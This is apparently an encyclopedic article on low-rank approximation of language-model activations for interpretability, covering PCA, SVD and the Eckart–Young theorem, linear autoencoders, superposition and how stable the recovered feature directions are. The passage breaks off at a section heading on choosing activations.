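# Low-rank approximation of neural activations for finding interpretable feature subspaces

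## Activations as a matrix and features as directions

Low-rank approximation of neural activations is a family of techniques for describing the internal state of a neural network with a small number of directions. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. Researchers record these vectors for many inputs, stack them into a matrix, and approximate it with a matrix that varies along only a few directions. They hope these directions correspond to meaningful features, such as the sentiment of a sentence or whether a text is in French or English. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

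Researchers were looking for directions in network activations before the field had its name. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an example from 1991, when Elman applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the hidden states of a simple recurrent network. PCA finds the directions along which data vary most, and Elman used it to follow the path of those states as the network processed a sentence word by word.

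### From text to a matrix

Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a running vector for each one. This running vector is the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for the token, and each layer $\ell$ then adds to it twice:

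$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention term moves information between positions in the text. Each attention head computes a set of weights over the tokens, takes a weighted sum of vectors that it derives from them, and writes the result into the stream. The MLP term (for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream:

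$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

The entries of the hidden vector, $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$, are the MLP neurons, which usually far outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream. Each component adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any layer equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components.

A researcher can record activations from the residual stream, the output of an attention module, or the MLP neurons. She picks one of these sites in one layer, runs text through the model, and records the vector at every token. These vectors form the activation matrix $X$, which has $n$ rows, one per token, and $d$ columns, one per dimension of the site. GPT-2 small has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons in each MLP, so a million tokens give a matrix with a million rows and either 768 or 3,072 columns.

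Shuffling the rows of $X$ doesn't change the directions or variances that PCA computes, so PCA reflects word order only to the extent that the network has already encoded it in the activation vectors. $X$ also depends on the text, so activations from a million tokens of Python will vary along different directions from those from a million tokens of news.

### Neurons, directions and subspaces

The simplest way to read $X$ is column by column. In the MLP, each column corresponds to a neuron, and there would be little need for another method if each neuron responded only to one clear property of the input, such as place names. Some neurons do, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reports that this seems rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

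A direction generalises the idea of a neuron. Any unit vector $v$ with $d$ entries defines a direction, and the dot product of $v$ with a row of $X$ gives that token's score along it. A neuron is the special case in which $v$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A subspace is the span of several directions, and some properties need more than one direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. A circle lies in a plane, and no single direction within that plane captures the cycle.

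Whether it makes sense to look at individual columns depends on the site. If we multiply the vectors in the residual stream by an invertible matrix $M$, and the weights that read from the stream by $M^{-1}$, the model computes exactly what it did before, but the coordinates of the stream change. (This ignores layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most accounts fold into the neighbouring weights.) The architecture gives the residual stream no special set of axes, so there is no reason to expect its 300th coordinate, for example, to mean anything.

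Unlike in the residual stream, the choice of axes matters for MLP neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each axis separately. Take two neurons with inputs $(1, -1)$ and the common function ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The output is $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the input by 45 degrees, it becomes $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The rotation has changed the result. Elhage and colleagues call a coordinate system whose axes matter in this way a privileged basis. It encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. This is a reason to build each direction from only a few coordinates when working with MLP neurons, and it doesn't apply to the residual stream.

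### The linear representation hypothesis

Looking for directions presupposes that there are meaningful directions to find. The linear representation hypothesis says so: each feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, has its own direction, and an activation vector is approximately a sum

$$x \approx s_1 v_1 + s_2 v_2 + \dots + s_N v_N,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $s_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. The features themselves can be very complicated functions of the text. Only the last step, from feature strengths to activations, has to be linear.

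It is reasonable to expect networks to represent features as directions, because most of their arithmetic consists of linear maps and a neuron in the next layer can pick up such a feature with a single dot product. There is also a good deal of evidence for this, much of it from linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained to predict a property from activations. A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the property is defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello, which Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. Probes that classified stones as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that classified them as "my stone" or "your stone" reached 99%.

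Lee and colleagues list other counterexamples besides the circles for weekdays and months, including spirals for numbers in addition problems and, in a recurrent network, concentric shells for token position. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. No counterexample can refute the weak form, that some features are directions, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question is not one of them.

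Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name a model, a location in it, a feature and a set of data. This is especially useful for low-rank methods, because the matrix $X$ already fixes the model, the location and the data, and the method has to supply the feature. The circle of weekdays is evidence against one direction per feature, but it lies in a plane, which is still a linear subspace, so a method that returns subspaces could find that plane.

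According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents many more features than it has dimensions ($N$ much larger than $d$), along directions that are nearly orthogonal. An active feature then produces a small false signal, called interference, along the directions of other features. The network can tolerate this interference if few features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) argues that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even when later layers must read them out linearly. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains unproven in large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

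### One template for many methods

Nearly all the methods in this area fit one formula:

$$X \approx SD.$$

Each of the $k$ rows of the matrix $D$ is a direction, and its $d$ entries are called loadings. The matrix $S$ has $n$ rows and $k$ columns and holds the scores. Each token's activation vector is approximately a sum of the $k$ directions, weighted by that token's scores. The product $SD$ has rank at most $k$, so the approximation is called low-rank when $k$ is smaller than $d$. With $k = 10$, it represents the million GPT-2 vectors with about 10 million numbers instead of 768 million.

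The formula does not settle which directions to report. For any invertible $k \times k$ matrix $R$,

$$SD = (SR^{-1})(RD),$$

so a different set of directions, with scores to match, rebuilds $X$ equally well. Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" look like two features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" look like mixtures of features. But the two pairs span the same plane, and the rebuilding error cannot tell them apart. Something else has to choose, and that is the job of the constraints. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, made this explicit for image classifiers by writing PCA, clustering, nonnegative factorisation and sparse autoencoders as one optimisation problem under different constraints. The table extends their list.

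| Method | Constraint on the scores $S$ | Constraint on the directions $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | none | orthogonal, unit length |
| Sparse PCA | none | few nonzero loadings in each direction |
| Nonnegative PCA | none | no negative loadings |
| Nonnegative matrix factorisation | no negative scores | no negative loadings |
| Semi-nonnegative factorisation | no negative scores | none |
| k-means clustering | a single 1 in each row, zeros elsewhere | none |
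| Sparse autoencoder | few nonzero scores in each row | more directions than dimensions |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reconstruct activation vectors from a large dictionary of $m$ directions, called atoms. Its encoder computes each atom's score from the activation vector, and a penalty or a hard limit during training keeps all but a few scores at zero.

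An SAE is not strictly a low-rank approximation, because the product $SD$ can have full rank when $m$ is larger than $d$. PCA describes every token with the same $k$ directions, whereas an SAE describes each token with its own small set of directions from a large shared dictionary. Both methods assume linearity. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that most SAEs, like classical dictionary learning, assume a linear relation between concepts and activations.

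### Rebuilding, naming and use

People usually apply these methods to reconstruct activations accurately, to find directions that a person can name, or to find what the model uses to produce its output. Papers often fail to distinguish these goals.

The easiest property to measure is how closely $SD$ reconstructs $X$, using the sum of the squared entries of $X - SD$. PCA gives the smallest possible error for a given $k$, by the Eckart–Young theorem. On activations of the image classifier ResNet50, Fel and colleagues measured a relative error of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for nonnegative factorisation and 0.66 for k-means. But when they repeated the analysis on different subsets of the images, the PCA directions changed the most, with an instability score of 0.38, against 0.14 for nonnegative factorisation and 0.08 for k-means. A name for a direction is hard to trust if the direction changes with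 the sample. They also note that PCA may miss a feature that hardly varies, such as "dog's head" when every image shows a dog, even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

Older work on word vectors shows that methods with similar predictive accuracy can differ in how interpretable their dimensions are. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2012 study in which Murphy and colleagues compared singular value decomposition (SVD), the factorization behind PCA, with a sparse nonnegative method. The two methods predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well. On a test of whether people could make sense of individual dimensions, precision was 46% for SVD and 92% for the sparse nonnegative method.

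Asking people is slow, so most current work uses an automated method called explanation scoring. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced the procedure. A language model generates a short description of what activates a neuron, based on passages where the neuron fires strongly. A language model then predicts the neuron's activations on other text from the description alone, and the score measures how well the predictions match the actual activations. The procedure works for any direction because it requires only one number per token. Versions that need less compute predict only whether a passage, or a highlighted token in it, activates the neuron or direction.

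These scores need careful reading. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, gives its judge 14 passages per unit, of which 10 are random and 4 come from text that activates the unit. The score is the judge's accuracy over all 14, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains. If the unit doesn't activate on the random passages, a judge that always answers that no passage activates it scores 10 out of 14, or 71%. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) adds that the choices made in generating an explanation can also change the score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) includes a useful control, a scoring model trained with the explanation left blank, which shows how much a model can get right without the explanation.

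A poor description can also get a high score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found that even the top 0.6%, by GPT-4's own assessment, were far from faithful. Interventions on those neurons showed that the most confident descriptions had "little to no causal efficacy".

The last test is whether the model uses the feature. A probe can show that a feature is decodable from the activations, but later layers may ignore it, so researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. The most common method is steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) takes two contrasting prompts, such as one for love and one for hate, and subtracts the residual-stream activations of the second from those of the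 first. Adding the difference to the residual stream on a new prompt should tilt the output towards love. Researchers can also remove a direction or replace activations with values from another input.

Successful steering along a direction is good evidence that the direction matters, but weaker evidence that it is the feature. Researchers have found a single direction that turns a model's refusals on and off, but Barez and colleagues warn that the same model may also have other representations of refusal that nobody has identified. A direction that reads a feature well is also not necessarily the right one to add. Yao and colleagues show that probe weights and steering vectors, although both are lists of $d$ numbers, transform differently under a change of coordinates, so treating one as the other requires an extra assumption about geometry. A principal component has no preferred sign or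 natural length, so anyone steering along one must choose both.

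## What the Eckart–Young theorem guarantees

The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the closest possible reconstruction of activations from $k$ directions. It splits the activation matrix $X$ into a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size. If we keep the $k$ largest, no other matrix of rank $k$ comes closer to $X$. This solution doesn't depend on whether a direction means anything, and the short proof shows which properties of the data do determine it.

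### The singular value decomposition

Suppose $X$ has at least as many rows as columns, as it does when there are more tokens than dimensions. Then $X$ always has a factorisation

$$X = U\Sigma V^\top = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots + \sigma_d u_d v_d^\top.$$

The vectors $v_1, \dots, v_d$ are the right singular vectors. Each has $d$ entries and unit length, and they are orthogonal to one another, so they form a new set of axes for the activation space. The left singular vectors $u_j$ have one entry per token and are also orthogonal with unit length. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d \ge 0$ are the strengths of the pieces.

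Row $i$ of the piece $\sigma_j u_j v_j^\top$ is $v_j$ multiplied by token $i$'s score along $v_j$, which is $\sigma_j$ times the $i$-th entry of $u_j$. Because $u_j$ has unit length, the squared scores of all the tokens sum to $\sigma_j^2$. A large singular value can therefore come from many tokens with moderate scores or from a few with very large ones.

The truncated SVD keeps the first $k$ pieces:

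$$X_k = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \dots + \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top = X V_k V_k^\top,$$

where $V_k$ is the $d \times k$ matrix with columns $v_1, \dots, v_k$. In the template $X \approx SD$, the directions are $D = V_k^\top$ and the scores are $S = XV_k$.

### The theorem

We measure how close two matrices are by taking a norm of their difference, the error matrix. The Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $A$. The spectral norm $\|A\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $A$ stretches any vector, and it equals the largest singular value of $A$. The Frobenius norm of an error matrix combines the error over all directions, while the spectral norm measures only the error in the worst direction.

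The Eckart–Young theorem covers both. For every matrix $B$ of rank at most $k$,

$$\|X - B\|_F \ge \|X - X_k\|_F = \sqrt{\sigma_{k+1}^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2},$$

$$\|X - B\|_2 \ge \|X - X_k\|_2 = \sigma_{k+1}.$$

The singular values alone determine the smallest possible error at every rank. If they are 10, 5, 2 and 1, the best rank-2 approximation has a Frobenius error of $\sqrt{4 + 1} \approx 2.24$ and a spectral error of 2. It keeps $125/130$, or about 96%, of the sum of the squared singular values.

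*The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank* (Eckart and Young, 1936) proved the Frobenius case for a problem in psychology. The matrix held many people's scores on a battery of tests, and under the factor theory of the time, a few underlying abilities could account for those scores. The paper also showed that in a matrix of rank $r$, the $k$ largest singular values account for at least $k/r$ of the sum of squared singular values. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so the top ten singular directions keep at least $10/768$, or 1.3%, of that sum for any set of activations. The minimum occurs when all the singular values are equal.

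Li and Strang, in *An elementary proof of Mirsky's low rank approximation theorem*, trace the Frobenius result to Erhard Schmidt's 1907 paper on integral equations and say that Eckart and Young rediscovered it. In 1960 Leon Mirsky extended the result by proving that the truncated SVD is optimal in every unitarily invariant norm, meaning every norm that doesn't change when we rotate or reflect the rows or columns of a matrix. These norms depend only on the singular values. They include the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, and the Ky Fan norms, which add up only the largest few (*What Is a Unitarily Invariant Norm?*, 2021).

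A norm that is unchanged by rotation doesn't depend on the choice of axes, so the best approximation can't take advantage of the privileged basis of MLP neurons. If we rotate the activation space, the best subspace rotates with it. The theorem no longer applies if a researcher weights the squared errors to make some entries of $X$ count more than others, and there is generally no formula for the best approximation in that case.

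### Why truncation is optimal

The proof for the Frobenius norm needs only Pythagoras' theorem and some routine algebra. Let $B$ be any matrix of rank at most $k$. Its rows lie in some $k$-dimensional subspace $W$ (if they span fewer dimensions, we can add arbitrary ones). Let $P$ be the $d \times d$ matrix that projects vectors orthogonally onto $W$.

The nearest point in $W$ to a row of $X$ is that row's projection. Replacing each row of $B$ with the projection of the matching row of $X$ can therefore only reduce the error:

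$$\|X - B\|_F^2 \ge \|X - XP\|_F^2.$$

The best choice of $B$ is now settled once we know $W$, and only the choice of subspace remains. Each row of $X$ splits into its projection and a remainder at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, applied to each row and summed,

$$\|X - XP\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 - \|XP\|_F^2.$$

Since $\|X\|_F^2$ is fixed, the subspace that loses least is the one that captures most. To see how much a subspace can capture, substitute the SVD. The matrix $XP$ is the sum of the pieces $\sigma_j u_j (Pv_j)^\top$, and because the $u_j$ are orthonormal the squares add without cross terms:

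$$\|XP\|_F^2 = \sum_{j=1}^d \sigma_j^2 c_j, \qquad c_j = \|Pv_j\|^2.$$

The number $c_j$ is the fraction of $v_j$'s squared length that lies inside $W$, so it is between 0 and 1. The $c_j$ add up to $k$ because their sum is the trace of $P$, and the trace of a projection is the dimension of the space it projects onto.

We therefore have a budget of $k$ to spread over the squared singular values, with at most 1 on each. The best plan is to put 1 on each of the $k$ largest. To check this, let $L = c_{k+1} + \dots + c_d$ be the amount spent outside the top $k$. The top $k$ then fall short of full weight by the same total, $L$. Each unit of weight moved out of the top $k$ loses at least $\sigma_k^2$ and gains at most $\sigma_{k+1}^2$, so

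$$\left(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2\right) - \|XP\|_F^2 \ge (\sigma_k^2 - \sigma_{k+1}^2)\,L \ge 0.$$

No subspace of dimension $k$ captures more than $\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2$ of the squared Frobenius norm of $X$, so no matrix $B$ of rank at most $k$ has a squared error below $\sigma_{k+1}^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2$. The matrix $X_k$ achieves that error because $X - X_k$ is the sum of the discarded pieces.

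The last inequality also shows when the optimum is unique. If $\sigma_k > \sigma_{k+1}$, any subspace with $L > 0$ does worse, so $X_k$ is the only optimum. If the two are equal, we can swap $v_k$ for $v_{k+1}$ without changing the error. *A Generalization of the Eckart-Young-Mirsky Matrix Approximation Theorem* (Golub, Hoffman and Stewart, 1987) states the condition in this form for the Frobenius norm. In the spectral norm, the optimum may not be unique even when $\sigma_k > \sigma_{k+1}$. For example, keeping only the 3 in a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2 gives an optimal rank-1 approximation with a spectral error of 2, and replacing that 3 with a 4 gives the same error.

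The lower bound for the spectral norm has an even shorter argument, which Li and Strang use as the starting point of their proof of Mirsky's theorem. The vectors $v_1, \dots, v_{k+1}$ span $k+1$ dimensions and $B$ has rank at most $k$, so $B$ sends some unit vector $z$ in that span to zero. Then $(X-B)z = Xz$, which has length at least $\sigma_{k+1}$ because $z$ is a unit vector in the span. Li and Strang extend this idea to show that the $j$-th singular value of $X - B$ is at least $\sigma_{k+j}$ for every $j$. Squaring and adding these bounds gives the Frobenius bound as well.

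### Centring turns the truncated SVD into PCA

PCA has a different starting point. Its first component is the unit vector along which the activations have the greatest variance, its second is the unit vector of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Variance measures spread around the mean, whereas singular values measure distance from the origin. To connect the two, let $\mu$ be the average row of $X$, and subtract it from every row to get the centred matrix $X_c$. The covariance matrix is

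$$C = \tfrac{1}{n} X_c^\top X_c.$$

The variance along a unit vector $v$ is $v^\top C v$. If $X_c = U\Sigma V^\top$, then $C = V(\Sigma^2/n)V^\top$, because $U^\top U$ is the identity. The right singular vectors of $X_c$ are therefore the eigenvectors of $C$, and the eigenvalues are $\lambda_j = \sigma_j^2/n$. These eigenvectors are the principal components, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance along component $j$. The explained variance of the first $k$ is

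$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}.$$

The subspace that captures the most variance also gives the least squared error, by Pythagoras' theorem. Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis (2015) caution in *Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA* that maximizing variance and minimizing error can have different solutions under constraints, such as a limit on the number of nonzero loadings.

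Without centring, the truncated SVD can return something quite different. For the original matrix,

$$\tfrac{1}{n} X^\top X = C + \mu\mu^\top,$$

so a large mean acts like a large extra variance along $\mu$. Take two-dimensional activations with mean $(10, 0)$, a variance of 1 along the horizontal axis, a variance of 4 along the vertical axis and no correlation. The matrix on the left has 101 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first singular vector of $X$ is horizontal. The first principal component is vertical. A researcher who forgot to centre would report the offset that all tokens share as the main way in which they differ.

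Centring also follows from a result by Golub and colleagues, who find the best low-rank approximation of a matrix when some of its columns must stay unchanged. If we attach a column of ones to $X$ and hold it fixed, their solution subtracts the column means from $X$, truncates the SVD of what remains and adds the means back. This is PCA with a mean term, so subtracting the mean is optimal if the $k$-dimensional subspace can be shifted away from the origin.

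Plaut (2018) points out in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* that we can build up the covariance matrix one observation at a time, so we don't need to hold all of $X$ in memory. For the residual stream of GPT-2 small, this matrix has $768^2$ entries, or about 590,000, however many tokens we record.

### Linear autoencoders find the subspace but not the axes

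We can also reach the same subspace by training a neural network. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow hidden layer. In the linear version, an encoder matrix $E$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns turns activations into scores, and a decoder $D$ with $k$ rows and $d$ columns turns the scores back into activations. Training minimises

$$\|X_c - X_c E D\|_F^2.$$

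The product $X_cED$ has rank at most $k$, so the Eckart–Young theorem limits how low this loss can go. Setting $E = V_k$ and $D = V_k^\top$ reaches the limit. (A bias term in the decoder can do the centring, so the data need not be centred in advance.)

The loss is not convex in $E$ and $D$ together, so it is less obvious that training will reach the minimum. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, classified every point where the gradient is zero, assuming the covariance matrix has distinct, positive eigenvalues. If both matrices have full rank at such a point, the network projects onto the span of some $k$ eigenvectors. The top $k$ give a minimum, and every other choice gives a saddle point, where the loss decreases in some direction. For example, with four dimensions and two hidden units, there are six pairs of eigenvectors. One gives the minimum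 and the other five give saddles. The remaining zero-gradient points, where the matrices lack full rank, are saddles too. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, later proved that linear networks of any depth also have no local minima worse than the global one.

But only the projection is unique at the minimum. As in the general template, we can replace $D$ with $RD$ and $E$ with $ER^{-1}$ for any invertible $k \times k$ matrix $R$. The decoder can therefore end up with any basis of the principal subspace, and the rows of $D$ need not be orthogonal. Baldi and Hornik expected $R$ to look "random" after ordinary training. They suggested that this was why earlier simulations hadn't revealed the connection with PCA, and why the hidden units in those simulations seemed to contribute equally.

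Plaut trained such a network on images of handwritten digits, compressing 784 pixels to 16 hidden units. The decoder's directions looked entirely different from the principal components, and the scores were correlated and in no particular order. The solutions for different $k$ are also not nested. Dropping the last six of 16 principal components leaves the best ten, but dropping six of the autoencoder's hidden units may not leave the best ten-dimensional approximation.

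Plaut found that an SVD of the decoder's weights approximately recovered the principal components. He first claimed a proof that this always works, then found an error in it and downgraded the claim to a hypothesis. The claim can't hold in general for a plain linear autoencoder, because $R$ is arbitrary and the decoder's singular vectors change with it. But he also reported that weight decay helped, which probably explains his result. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights (an $L_2$ penalty), and Kunin, Bloom and colleagues proved in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) that with such a penalty the decoder's singular vectors are the principal directions. The penalty shrinks weak directions proportionally more than strong ones, so their order can be recovered from the decoder's weights.

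Even then, individual hidden units do not line up with the components, because rotating the hidden layer leaves a uniform $L_2$ penalty unchanged. *PCAE* (2026) describes this penalty as reducing the freedom in $R$ from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections. Penalizing each hidden unit with a different strength removes the remaining freedom. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) uses such a penalty, which changes under rotation, to align each unit with one component. These axes come from the penalty strengths the researcher chose, since the reconstruction loss is the same whether or not the units align with them.

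### What PCA adds to the theorem

The same freedom exists in the SVD. If we rotate the principal components within their subspace and adjust the scores to match, they reconstruct the activations just as accurately. The theorem determines only the subspace, so any claim about a particular direction inside it needs separate justification.

To choose its axes, PCA further requires that the directions be orthogonal and that the scores along different directions be uncorrelated. Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis note that only the right singular vectors meet both requirements. This holds as long as no two singular values are equal. PCA then orders the directions by variance.

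Uncorrelated scores and orthogonal directions are convenient for compressing data, but there is little reason to expect them of features. The features "is in French" and "contains accented letters" are correlated in most collections of text, so no pair of uncorrelated scores can match them. Feature directions need not be orthogonal, and they cannot all be if there are more features than dimensions.

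Ordering by variance can also mislead, because variance combines how often a feature occurs with how strongly it activates. Suppose one feature is present on one token in a thousand with strength 10, and another on half of all tokens with strength 1. Their variances are about 0.10 and 0.25, so the rare feature ranks lower despite being ten times as strong when it occurs. If $k$ is small, the approximation may leave it out entirely. The order also doesn't measure how much the network relies on either feature.

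In the last part of their paper, Eckart and Young asked whether the components of a score matrix could be read as the independent factors behind people's performance. They proposed giving the same tests to two groups of people and decomposing each group's scores separately. The interpretation would be appropriate if the two groups' directions in the space of tests agreed within reasonable error. The equivalent check for a language model is to run PCA on activations from two separate samples of text and compare the components.

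This is a sensible check, and components that fail it are hard to take seriously. But passing it is much weaker evidence than Eckart and Young suggested, because two samples with the same covariance matrix will give the same components even if those components are mixtures of the real factors.

### Two features that PCA cannot separate

Suppose a network has a two-dimensional activation space and represents two features, along the unit vectors

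$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = (0.6, 0.8).$$

The angle between the feature directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ has a cosine of 0.6, so it is about 53 degrees. Each activation is $x = s_1 f_1 + s_2 f_2$, where the strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, there is no noise, there are no more features than dimensions, and we have unlimited data.

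Because the strengths are independent, the covariance matrix is the sum of one term for each feature:

$$C = f_1f_1^\top + f_2f_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues add up to 2 (the trace) and multiply to 0.64 (the determinant), so they are 1.6 and 0.4. We can find the eigenvectors without solving any more equations. Multiplying $C$ by $f_1 + f_2$ gives $1.6\,(f_1 + f_2)$, and multiplying it by $f_1 - f_2$ gives $0.4\,(f_1 - f_2)$. The principal components are therefore the sum and the difference of the feature directions, scaled to unit length:

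$$v_1 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\|f_1 + f_2\|} \approx (0.894,\ 0.447), \qquad v_2 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\|f_1 - f_2\|} \approx (0.447,\ -0.894).$$

The first component has a cosine of 0.894 with both features, so it lies halfway between them, about 27 degrees from each. The second has cosines of 0.447 and −0.447. With $k = 2$, PCA recovers the plane and reconstructs every activation without error, but neither component points along a feature.

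Someone interpreting these components would probably misread them. The score along $v_1$ is $0.894\,(s_1 + s_2)$, so the highest-scoring tokens are those where both features are strong. If the features were "is in French" and "is formal", the top examples would be formal French text, and "formal French" would seem like a good name. The component also explains 80% of the variance. Yet a token with $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0$ gets the same score as one with the strengths reversed.

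The failure doesn't come from the way we compute PCA. The covariance matrix also equals

$$C = 1.6\,v_1v_1^\top + 0.4\,v_2v_2^\top,$$

which is what we would get from a different network whose features really did lie along $v_1$ and $v_2$, with variances of 1.6 and 0.4. The two networks have the same covariance matrix, so no method that uses only the covariance can give the right answer for both. Separating them takes further information, such as the shape of the distribution of scores, which independent component analysis uses.

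Changing the variances helps only partly. If we give $s_1$ a variance of 4 and leave $s_2$ at 1, the first component moves to about 7 degrees from $f_1$ (cosine 0.992). But the second component must be orthogonal to the first, so it is 44 degrees from $f_2$.

PCA can also fail to recover features that are orthogonal. With $f_2 = (0, 1)$ and equal variances, $C$ is the identity matrix, so every direction has a variance of 1 and any pair of perpendicular axes qualifies as principal components. PCA recovers both of two uncorrelated features only if their directions are orthogonal and their variances differ.

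### Tied singular values and the eigengap

Exact ties between eigenvalues are rare in real activations, but near-ties cause almost as much trouble because we estimate the covariance matrix from a sample. The eigengap, which is the distance between an eigenvalue and its neighbours, affects how far the components of the estimate $\hat{C}$ can differ from those of $C$, the covariance matrix for the full distribution of text.

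The classic result is a theorem by Davis and Kahan from 1970. Its usual form needs a gap between eigenvalues of $C$ and eigenvalues of $\hat{C}$, which is awkward because the second set changes with the sample. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that uses only the eigenvalues of $C$. If $\theta_j$ is the angle between component $j$ of $C$ and component $j$ of $\hat{C}$, then

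$$\sin\theta_j \le \frac{2\,\|\hat{C} - C\|_2}{\min(\lambda_{j-1} - \lambda_j,\ \lambda_j - \lambda_{j+1})}.$$

The numerator measures the sampling error, and the denominator is the eigengap, which for the first and last components is the gap to their only neighbor. The bound is a worst-case guarantee and can be very loose. If the sample variance were too high by the same amount in every direction, the components wouldn't move, but the bound would still be positive. In other cases the bound is close to the actual sine. Yu and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the sine is exactly half the bound.

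In the example with $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the gap is $1.6 - 0.4 = 1.2$. If the sampling error is 0.06, the sine is at most 0.1, and the estimated components are within 6 degrees of the true ones. If the features are instead almost orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.05, the eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.95 and the gap is 0.1. The bound is then 1.2, which is uninformative because a sine can't exceed 1. An error of 0.06 could lower the larger eigenvalue to 0.99 and raise the smaller one to 1.01, and then the first component of the sample would be the second component of the full distribution.

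The subspace as a whole can be much more stable than the axes inside it. For the span of the top $k$ components, only the gap at the cut-off matters. If $\Theta$ is the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces, a lemma in *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives

$$\sin\Theta \le \frac{2\,\|\hat{C} - C\|_2}{\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1}}.$$

With eigenvalues of 5, 4.99 and 1 and the same sampling error of 0.06, the plane of the top two components is stable to within 2 degrees, because the gap below it is 3.99. The gap between the top two eigenvalues is only 0.01, so the two axes could point anywhere within that plane. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) mentions that the original theorem is about subspaces to avoid the difficulty with repeated eigenvalues. Two estimates of the same subspace may agree only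 after we rotate one set of axes to match the other.

This is a plausible cause of the instability that Fel and colleagues found when they repeated PCA on different subsets of images. Before naming a component, a researcher can compare its eigenvalue with the neighbouring ones. If they are close, the researcher can report the subspace that those components span instead of the single direction.

The proof of the Eckart–Young theorem shows that replacing $v_k$ with $v_{k+1}$ raises the squared reconstruction error by only $\sigma_k^2 - \sigma_{k+1}^2$. When this gap is small, quite different subspaces reconstruct the activations almost equally well, so the error barely distinguishes them.

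More data makes the components more stable, since the sampling error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of independent observations. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so a million of them reduce the error less than a million independent observations would. But the components converge to the eigenvectors of $C$, which may not be the feature directions. With $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the first component converges to the midpoint between the two features rather than to either feature.

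## Running PCA on a model's activations

PCA takes only a few lines of code. Most of the work is choosing which activations to record and checking whether the model uses the components PCA finds. Small choices can change the result a lot. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text cuts the first component's share of the variance from about 97% to less than 4%.

### Choosing the activations

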